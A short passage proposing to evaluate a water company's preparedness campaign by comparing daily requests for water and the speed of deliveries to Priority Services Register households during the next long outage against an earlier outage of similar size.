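The next long water outage will test the campaign better than any survey, even if the cause is a frozen pipe. The water company could record how many households ask for water on each of the first three days and compare the numbers with those from an earlier outage of similar size. If the campaign has worked, fewer people should queue on the first day, and deliveries should reach people on the Priority Services Register sooner.
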